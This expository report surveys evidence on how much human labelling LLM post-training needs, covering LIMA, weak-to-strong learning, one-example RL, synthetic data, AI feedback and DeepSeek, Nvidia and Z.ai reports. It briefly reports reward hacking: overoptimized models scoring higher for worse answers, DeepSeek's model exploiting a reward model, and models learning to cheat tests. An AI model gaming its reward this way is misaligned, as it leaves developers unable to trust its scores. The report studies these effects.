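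We cannot tell from this experiment whether the 175-billion-parameter model needed fewer labels than the small one, because Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes but did not work out how many labels each would need to reach a given level of performance. They also relied mainly on which answers contractors preferred, and a small model that follows instructions can win such comparisons without being able to do harder work.

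### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (2023) turned the explanation into an explicit claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with users, so a rather small set of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and answers, partly from community question-and-answer sites and partly by writing their own, with varied prompts and answers in a similar style.

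The model had 65 billion parameters and received no preference training, according to the abstract quoted in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper about a system that summarises scientific literature. The paper also quotes the proposal for URIAL, a later method that aligns a model without fine-tuning.

LIMA used far fewer examples than InstructGPT, but its base model had fewer parameters than the largest GPT-3, so scaling up parameters alone cannot explain the smaller dataset. The two projects also differed in their choice of examples, pretraining and standard of success.

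The main criticism of LIMA is that it measured how often its model's answers won comparisons with other models' answers, and an answer can win on style even if its reasoning is wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) therefore compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either grade-school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific examples led to far better results.

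This shows that 1,000 examples of good style don't replace training on the task. But it doesn't prove that the task examples taught a new skill, since a pretrained model has seen plenty of arithmetic. The task examples may have brought out a skill that chat-style examples left unused. Either way, 1,000 is a small number of examples.

### Demonstrations, rankings and model size

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, divided between demonstrations and preference data. With demonstrations alone, performance kept improving as the budget grew, at every model size. With preference data alone, the smallest models hardly improved on any task. Larger models improved at summarising and following instructions once they had enough data, but only modestly at mathematics.

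The problem with mathematics was largely the format of the answers. The untuned model often answered with just a word or phrase instead of working through the problem, and preference training could not easily correct this because it penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour. When the researchers first spent less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations, scores on mathematical and similar tests rose by 15% to 20%. A few demonstrations taught the model to show its steps, which the preference data could then refine.

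For some tasks, a larger model can make use of a cheaper kind of label. The mix of label types also mattered a great deal. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. A fourfold difference in the number of examples needed could easily hide the effect of model size in any comparison between developers. Models wrote part of the data, and Raghavendra and colleagues left models above 10 billion parameters to later work.

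### Diminishing returns to rankings

Rankings are also limited because a reward model trained on them copies people's preferences imperfectly, so a model trained too hard against it eventually earns higher scores for worse answers. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it without human labels in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They could then compare the score that training pushed up with the gold score, which was supposed to rise with it.

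They also tried two sizes of the model that produces the answers, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. When trained against the same reward model, the larger one improved less from its starting score to its peak. It did not overoptimize more, and both peaked after drifting about equally far from their original behaviour. The smaller gain would be expected if the larger model had already learned more of the desired behaviour in pretraining, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

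A follow-up asked how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model post-training as picking the best of many candidate answers. The quality of each candidate is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain over a random choice can therefore be no more than

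σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

since even the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. The drift K from the original model sets a second limit, σ × √(2K), and the smaller of the two applies. When comparisons are the limit, squaring their number raises the possible gain by only about 40%. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would have roughly that effect.

The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguished between them. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The pattern was similar for reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and for the two smaller models it held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

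In this setup, comparisons can only help to choose among answers that the model already produces. The law therefore describes how comparisons bring out existing skills, and it can't estimate the cost of teaching a new one. When bringing out existing skills, a developer who keeps buying the same sort of ranking will soon get very little for the money. Aouad and colleagues list a test with real human preferences as future work.

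### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried to distinguish more directly between teaching a model new abilities and bringing out those it already has. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly comparable to GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, whereas it should have repeated that model's mistakes if it had learned only what the labels contained. With an added training term that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks.

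They measured success by how much of the gap the strong model closed. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has closed half the gap.

The weak model's labels could not have supplied abilities that it lacked, so this result is some of the clearest evidence for the explanation. It also suggests that a larger model may tolerate cheaper or less expert labelling. But ordinary fine-tuning left much of the strong model's ability unused. The experiment also used a weak model in place of people, whose mistakes may be easier for a strong model to imitate.

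### Reinforcement learning from one example

The most extreme result comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised for mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

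Wang and colleagues examine in detail another problem that also worked well on its own. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training on it, the model could usually manage every step except the last, working out the cube root of 2,048. The answer key was also slightly wrong, giving 12.8 when the correct value is closer to 12.7. A problem like this can't have taught the model much mathematics.

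It did give the model something to practise on. The model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at each training step. Before the hundredth step it was already solving the problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand further steps. By step 1,400 it had written about 1.4 million answers. A great deal of computation had replaced additional problems, roughly as an advocate of scaling would hope.

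Gains also spread beyond the topic of the example. Training on a geometry problem could improve algebra, and training on one mathematics problem raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reported gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one well-chosen mathematics problem. An artificial problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one.

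Wang and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt that the model became much better at reasoning. Correcting the format of the answers may explain most of the improvement from some examples and a large part of the gain from the full set. In another test, they removed the reward and trained the model only to make its outputs more varied. Its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from the single problem. Since this training gave the model no information about which answers were correct, its original score must have understated what it could already do.

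To choose the single example, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its success on each one varied. This step was not essential, because almost any problem they tried improved the MATH500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems on which it was hard for the model to earn any reward.

The explanation predicts those two failures, which are probably more relevant to frontier developers than the successes. The benchmarks mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which a specialised model had already learned a good deal about. Wang and colleagues repeated the result with other models of up to 7 billion parameters, but did not test whether larger models need fewer examples. When a frontier model never completes a kind of task, more practice on it won't help, and the developer needs easier tasks that lead up to it or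 a demonstration from someone who can do it.

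## Experiments on replacing human labour with models and automatic checks

When a model lacks a demonstration it needs to learn a skill, another model may be able to write it instead of a person. Models can also judge answers or build the programs that check them. If these substitutes work, the human labour needed per skill can fall even when a larger model learns no more from each example than a smaller one. They also make dependence on human labour harder to trace, because developers usually trained the substitute models on human data too.

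### Examples written by a model

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, built a training set with almost no human work. They gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, three examples, each a task with an input, and had it write a fourth, such as correcting the errors in a muffin recipe. The same model then wrote the answers. Five sets of three examples produced 68,478 new ones, which the researchers expanded to 240,670 by having a model rephrase the instructions. They put the human contribution at 15 examples, or about an hour's work.

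Each generated example cost about $0.02, or $0.01 in the expanded set, compared with at least $0.50 for one from a human annotator. But when the researchers checked 200 generated examples by hand, only 113 had a sensible task, a matching input and a correct answer.

The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 64,000 of the noisy generated examples, and the same model on 64,000 examples from a collection that people had put together by hand. The model trained on generated data scored slightly lower on the collection's own test (51.9 against 54.0) but higher on a test of elementary language skills (42.0 against 34.6). At equal cost, training on generated data gave better results even on the collection's own test.

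A further experiment shows how much the method depended on the human data used to train text-davinci-002. A model trained on 2,000 examples written entirely by text-davinci-002 scored 48.7. The score was 44.2 when the original GPT-3 invented the tasks and text-davinci-002 only answered them, and it fell to 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote the answers as well.

The collapse is weaker evidence of dependence on earlier labelling than it looks, because GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then failed to stop, drifting into repetition. Honovich and colleagues thought some automatic clean-up might fix this, but they didn't try it. The human data had apparently taught text-davinci-002 to stop after answering more than it had taught it the tasks, which fits the idea that small amounts of human data bring out existing skills.

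### Human and model-written data on the same budget

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic examples at equal cost instead of in equal numbers, because cheaper examples save money only if they teach the model enough. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising forum posts. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, then trained on the pairs themselves with direct preference optimization, which uses preference data without a separate reward model.

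For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a randomly chosen persona and wrote a conversation or a post, followed by two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the two answers 32 times, in random order, and the answer that won most of the comparisons counted as preferred. The human pairs came from existing public datasets.

| | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarising |
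|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost per pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Pairs for $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |

Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost of the synthetic data, since writing took far fewer tokens. Using fewer than 32 votes per pair could make the data much cheaper still.

The researchers measured success by win rate, which is how often another model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rates levelled off or fell. On helpfulness, one model's win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. All the synthetic examples came from one small model and one judge, so additional examples probably contained little new information.

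Results with human data improved more slowly but kept improving. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs, the best human dataset overtook the synthetic peak on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it didn't catch up on summarising for any of them. Llama-3.1-8B reached 59% with human summaries and 72% with synthetic ones.

Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. On summarising, Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons before any training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 52% after 10,000. On both tasks, nearly every mixture of human and synthetic pairs did worse on average than the better source alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that on helpfulness, spending 99% of the budget on human pairs still buys more synthetic pairs than human ones.

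The price used for human labour is the weakest part of the cost comparison. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful answers from a model, a different job from that of the annotators whose data the study used. The $1.30 is an estimate of the cost of commissioning similar data again. The conclusions held at prices between $1.00 and $1.60, but neither task needed specialists, who cost far more.

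A model judge may also favour data that a model labelled. To check for this, two of the researchers each judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. These rates are reassuring, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

The results also depended on the source of the human data. One human dataset took its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it eventually made all three models less helpful than they were before training. The best dataset came from annotators who followed explicit guidelines. This suggests that careful commissioned labour can eventually produce better results than this particular synthetic data, at least on one task, but that a developer with only a few hundred dollars should spend it on model-generated data.

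### Judgements made by a model

The synthetic pairs above depended on a model's judgement, an idea Anthropic had developed in 2022 with Constitutional AI. In that method, a model answers a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. It then criticises its answer using a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful response, and rewrites the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers gives a new model, which produces two answers to each prompt. A model picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human rankings in training the reward model.

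Anthropic used a model and a list of only 16 written principles to replace human rankings of harmlessness, but still relied on people to judge helpfulness. It trained the reward model on about 183,000 comparisons made by a model and about 135,000 made by people. People had also written about 42,000 of the harmful prompts.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Google, made a more direct comparison. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model supplying the rankings. Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF. When they saw RLAIF and RLHF summaries side by side, they preferred each about equally often. The labelling model's agreement with human rankings rose from about 63% for the smallest version to 78% for the largest. Scale reduced the need for human labels here by producing a better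 labeller, an effect that the scaling formulas for text and fine-tuning data don't capture.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained small classifiers to find anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. Hostility is difficult to judge here because criticism of immigration policy doesn't count. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 of these for training and kept the other 1,200, each labelled by several people, for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of about 26,000 comments.

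The study also tested active learning, an older way to save labour. A person labels only the comments that the classifier selects as most informative, such as those it is least certain about. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for one of the four classifiers. Macro-F1 averages performance over hostile and other comments, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training labels | Number | Cost in the study | Macro-F1 |
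|---|---|---|---|
| Human, chosen by active learning | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| Human | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

The large set of GPT-5.2 labels gave better results than the human labels on three of the four classifiers and worse results on the fourth (0.718 versus 0.740). Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, were about as good as the human ones. Active learning gave no reliable advantage over choosing comments at random, perhaps because a model had already filtered the pool for relevant comments.

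Classifiers with similar scores made different mistakes. All of them flagged harmless comments more often than they missed hostile ones, but the average ratio was 2.1 to 1 with either human or GPT-5.2 labels and 3.2 to 1 with Qwen3.5 labels. Both models labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile. GPT-5.2's rate was 49 percentage points above the human rate.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2 labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A moderation team that reviews only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes.

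The roughly tenfold saving that Hakimi and colleagues describe covers only the cost of labelling and leaves out work that both approaches need. They first asked people a single broad question, and agreement was poor. They then split it into two (does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration, and does it portray them negatively?) and later gave GPT-5.2 the same two questions. With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt led to better classifiers than a single broad question, so the model benefited from what the researchers had learned by testing the task on people.

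The study uses the same average price for every comment, although three or six people labelled each test comment and only one person labelled each training comment. If the cost of the main round is instead split evenly across individual judgements, the 3,800 training comments cost about $165 to label and the 1,200 test comments about $250. A developer would still need the human-labelled test set to check GPT-5.2's labels, so the model replaced only the training labels, or about 40% of the human work in this study.

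### Answers checked by a program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no human judge, and it may not need human examples either. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this on a large scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents this model alongside a second one, DeepSeek-R1. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first training it on demonstrations.

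For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more probable and answers with a negative Aᵢ less probable. Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The mean correctness reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model has no difference to learn from.

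R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its own reasoning and tried alternatives, although nobody had written training examples of this.

However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek made R1 to correct these problems. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as a guide, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement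 learning.

DeepSeek later fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. An earlier stage of R1 had written several answers to each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered subjects such as writing and translation, and some came from the data for an earlier DeepSeek assistant. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models.

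| Test | R1-Zero | Pretrained model after the rewritten examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
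| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |

The additional data mainly improved how the model communicated. R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, and people could read its reasoning. R1 was only slightly better on AIME, and it was worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. It was much better at programming, but it also had more training on code, so the human contribution can't explain all of that gain.

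In the middle column, training on a few thousand examples raised the pretrained model's AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0%. R1-Zero generated the reasoning in those examples, and people only helped make it presentable, so a developer could obtain demonstrations of good mathematical reasoning without hiring mathematicians to write them.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to such reasoning is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, not large-scale human annotation. The mathematics scores support this conclusion. It is hard to tell how much annotation R1 itself took, because the description of the training data gives the number of examples but not the hours of work. It gives the size of the rewritten set only as "thousands", and gives no figure for how many of those examples the annotators wrote themselves.

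Training R1-Zero also required questions with answer keys. DeepSeek's set included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which gave the model plausible solutions to start from. Some of its web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from labour that OpenAI had commissioned.

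In subjects without checkable answers, DeepSeek relied more on the older methods. To train a reward model for helpfulness, it had its previous assistant judge 66,000 pairs of answers, four times each. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says such rewards were feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. For tasks with no reliable reward, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that people produced supervised examples and reinforcement learning was brief.

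### Self-play without human problems

A model that writes its own problems might not need the exam questions either. Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, trains one language model both to set programming puzzles and to solve them. For example, the task might be to find a short program's output for a given input, or an input that produces a given output. The Python interpreter runs the program to check that the puzzle is valid and the solution is correct. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets a larger reward for harder ones.

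This is close to how Go programs learned from their own games, with the interpreter in place of the rules of Go. Applied to models already pretrained on code, the method raised average scores on programming and mathematics tests by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points at 7 billion and 13.2 points at 14 billion. The gain grew with model size, which is consistent with the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, although three sizes are too few to establish a law.

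The "zero" refers to human-written problems and solutions in the self-play stage. The starting models had learned from huge amounts of human code, and the researchers chose the types of puzzle. Neither is commissioned labour in the usual sense, so the claim is fair for that stage of training. But the method needs something like an interpreter that can decide every case at almost no cost.

R-Zero, another method from 2025, has no outside check on its answers. One copy of a model sets mathematics problems, and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. Scores improved, but the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems became harder. More compute lets such a system produce more problems, but it doesn't make the answers reliable.

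### Environments built by models

Agent tasks need a workspace and tests as well as a question, and models can now build much of this too, particularly for software. SWE-smith, a 2025 project, takes an existing code repository and has models or simple programs insert faults that break some of its tests. Each fault becomes a repair task, and the original tests check the repair. The project made about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. People had already written the repositories and most of the tests for their own purposes, so the method reuses human work without commissioning more.

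Banerjee and colleagues point to two other projects that reuse less. In one, from 2025, model-based agents write entire software projects along with the tests. The other, from 2026, generates working, database-backed environments where a model can practise using tools. These projects should remove more of the engineering labour. They also make it more important to know whether a test measures what it should, since the same kind of model may write both the task and the grader and make the same mistake in each.

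DeepSeek dealt with this problem by checking model-generated tests against past human submissions. It had collected 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests weren't public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated possible tests. DeepSeek ran correct submissions on these tests and threw out any test they appeared to fail. From the rest, it kept tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an almost automatic process, but one that depends on having many correct and incorrect human attempts at the same problem. A popular programming contest produces thousands of such attempts, while a company's procedure for approving insurance claims probably produces far fewer, and they may be confidential.

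### One-off and recurring costs

A developer can reuse some of this human work, so the cost per training example is roughly F/n + c, where F is the cost of the reusable human work, n is the number of examples it supports and c is the cost of generating each one. In the TikTok study, F was about $250 for the test set, n was 24,774 and c was about a tenth of a cent. Including the test set raises the cost of each GPT-5.2 label to about 1.1 cents, ten times the cost of labelling alone. With a million comments, each label would cost just over a tenth of a cent.

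For a fixed task, then, F is close to a one-off cost. How often a developer has to pay it again depends on what changes:

| Human work behind the substitute | When the developer may have to pay again |
|---|---|
| Human data used to train the model that writes or judges examples | When the new model's answers are too good for it to judge, or the task is unfamiliar to it |
| Written principles and labelling guidelines | When the developer wants different behaviour or finds a case they don't cover |
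| Human-labelled test sets | For each new task, and when a different labelling model may make different mistakes |
| Problems, answer keys and tests | When the model solves nearly all of them or learns to cheat them |

Principles take the least human work to renew, because a page of text can govern hundreds of thousands of judgements. Problems stop being useful much sooner, as the model learns to solve them. R1-Zero scored 95.9% on the MATH500 test. If a training set were that easy, the 16 answers sampled for each question would all be correct at least half the time, and those questions would provide no training signal about correctness. The developer must then find harder questions, which fewer people can write as the model improves.

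It is an open question whether people have to write the training tasks. Absolute Zero generates harder puzzles automatically, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI labour now drives the improvement in RL environments. This is plausible in programming and much of mathematics, because automatic checks can easily reject a model's mistakes. For legal advice or medical care, a model can draft the task and the rubric, but an expert still has to establish that a high score means good work. Experts will probably have to do this again for every new kind of task, even if each one needs only a few judgements.

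## What developers report across model generations

Developers' reports are better evidence than experiments of what data they actually used, since experiments can only show what might replace human data. The most detailed reports describe open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Between 2023 and 2026, these reports moved from giving figures on answers that people wrote or ranked to giving figures on practice tasks that models built. Recent reports still describe roles for people, but mostly without numbers.

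### From writing answers to ranking them

For its Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, Meta started with public collections of instructions and answers, but *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of them lacked variety and quality. Meta got notably better results when it set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand that it had commissioned through data vendors. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, about twice as many as InstructGPT had used.

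Meta's researchers also compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and found that the model's were often about as good. The sample is too small to show that the model matched its annotators in general, but the result led Meta to put more annotation effort into preference rankings. An annotator who can't write a better answer than the model may still be able to tell which of two model answers is better.

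Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. The conversations averaged nearly 800 tokens, compared with about 250 in a public set of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic.

Meta needed these rankings just as much after its model improved. Training changed the model's answers, so a reward model trained on the old ones could quickly become less accurate. Meta therefore collected rankings of its latest models' answers in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the assistant.

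Meta's rankings also provide a rare test of the weak version of the scaling hypothesis on data that people were paid to produce. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of this data. With similar amounts, the larger models predicted the annotators' choices more accurately, so they would need fewer rankings to reach a given accuracy. Accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data, so scale had not made further rankings useless. However, the experiment measures how well a model recognises preferred answers, which may differ from how well it writes them.

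Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens of text, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2, according to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new rankings of answers and new fine-tuning examples in every round of post-training, and added examples from its latest models. Annotators also edited some of the preferred answers, which produced rankings of three: the edited answer, then the chosen one, then the rejected one.

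Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the rankings it had at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization. It treated older rankings as out of date for that step, at least. Meta's purchases of human data, like other such purchases, are only weak evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis.

### Nvidia's 20,000 human examples

Nvidia used far less human data to post-train Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. People annotated about 20,000 items, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference tuning. Models generated more than 98% of the examples, so the full set must have contained over a million.

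Nvidia chose this method because good human data is slow and expensive to collect. It used Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, to generate prompts about 3,000 topics and 29,000 programming and mathematics keywords. Nvidia also took real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. These were harder, and Mixtral's answers to them received lower helpfulness scores, on average, than its answers to the synthetic prompts. Even a million synthetic prompts may therefore leave out some of what users find difficult.

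The 10,000 items used to train the reward model made up less than 1% of the data, but they influenced much of the rest because Nvidia used the model to filter and rank the synthetic examples. The reward model learned to score answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When Nvidia released it, it had the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

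Llama 2 used about 70 times as many items of human data as Nemotron-4 340B but was less capable. Before post-training, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, while Nemotron scored 81.1%. By a simple count, dependence on human labour relative to capability fell sharply. It is unclear how much of the fall came from scale. Nemotron had nearly five times as many parameters and 4.5 times as much pretraining text, but it also drew on Mixtral's abilities, including any that Mistral had paid people to teach it.

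For a later model, described in *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia used synthetic data in pretraining, and on a much larger scale. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrote web text into more than 1.8 trillion tokens. Nemotron-4 340B expanded a collection of mathematical web pages from 14 billion to over 100 billion tokens, partly by turning technical documents into dialogues between a teacher and a student. In controlled experiments, the additional text raised scores on a test of grade-school mathematics by 18 points.

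Paying people to write 1.8 trillion tokens at Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low rate would have cost nearly $3 billion, assuming three words to every four tokens. Nvidia would presumably never have commissioned so much, so most of this text replaced no paid labour. The synthetic share is a poor measure of labour saved for the same reason. A developer with 20,000 human examples can raise the share from 98% to 99% by generating another million examples, without changing the work people do.

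Developers differ on whether to use synthetic text in pretraining. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes filters that keep AI-written text out of part of the model's pretraining data.

### Tasks that models build

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 85,267 practice tasks for agents, of four kinds:

| Kind of task | Number | Workspace | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
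| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real tools | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real tools | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real tools | Taken from the internet |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Built by models | Written by models |

Models wrote the prompts for 64% of these tasks, but the software tasks depend heavily on work programmers had already done. DeepSeek searched millions of records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for cases that included a description of a fault, a repair, and tests for the repair. An agent running on V3.2 installed the software and ran the tests. DeepSeek kept a case only if the programmer's repair made a failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked before.

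Models did much more of the work on the general tasks. To create a travel-planning task, for example, an agent fills a database with information about cities, hotels and restaurants, and writes functions to look it up. It then writes a simple request, a program that solves it and a second program that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the two programs. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the request harder and repeats the process.

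In one of the resulting tasks, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou on which no hotel, restaurant or attraction appears twice. The spending limit for meals on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but a short program can easily check one. Much professional work can't be checked this easily.

DeepSeek kept only the general tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 workspaces. This rule removes impossible tasks, but also solvable ones that are too hard for the model. Someone else would have to show that those tasks can be solved.

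Z.ai used other companies' models to help choose mathematics and science problems for GLM-5. It looked for problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. A developer that already has the strongest model can't use this method and may need people to help choose problems instead.

Z.ai also built more than 10,000 software workspaces from real bugs and their fixes in nine programming languages, using a process much like DeepSeek's. It generated thousands more tasks for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Models drafted and built these tasks from real examples, and another agent revised them according to rubrics people had written.

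*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes four sources of terminal tasks for a programming model. Experts wrote some by hand in 12 fields, including security and computational biology. More than 20 agents working in parallel wrote others, and some came from public datasets. The developers obtained over 100,000 more by converting existing software-repair tasks to a new format. Automatic conversion probably supplied far more tasks than the experts did, but the experts could write about fields that the existing tasks hardly covered.

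DeepSeek then began training its model to build tasks, rewarding it for tasks that were difficult and free of serious errors (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). For programming tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a project and designs the work, and another builds the workspace and its tests. Several other agents attempt the task. An inspector then looks for mistakes and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek calls the model's ability to build tasks "far from perfect", but it should improve as models do, which would reduce the human labour needed for each task.

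DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from V4.1-Flash's post-training to larger, more varied and more checkable synthetic data and workspaces. DeepSeek kept the training method fixed, so it did not test how much a better method would have added. The model still trailed much larger ones on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge. The gap could reflect its smaller size, a shortage of expert-written tasks, or both.

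### The work that people still did

Even with these automated processes, Z.ai used outside annotation vendors to help develop collections of mathematics and science problems, as well as questions designed to require a model to use tools. People also helped filter the data for role-playing conversations.

Experts wrote example answers for GLM-5 too. Z.ai found that models trained only on model-written answers drift towards a recognisable style, often wordy and formulaic, so it used the experts' answers as a standard for style and quality. In this case, using synthetic data created a new need for human writing.

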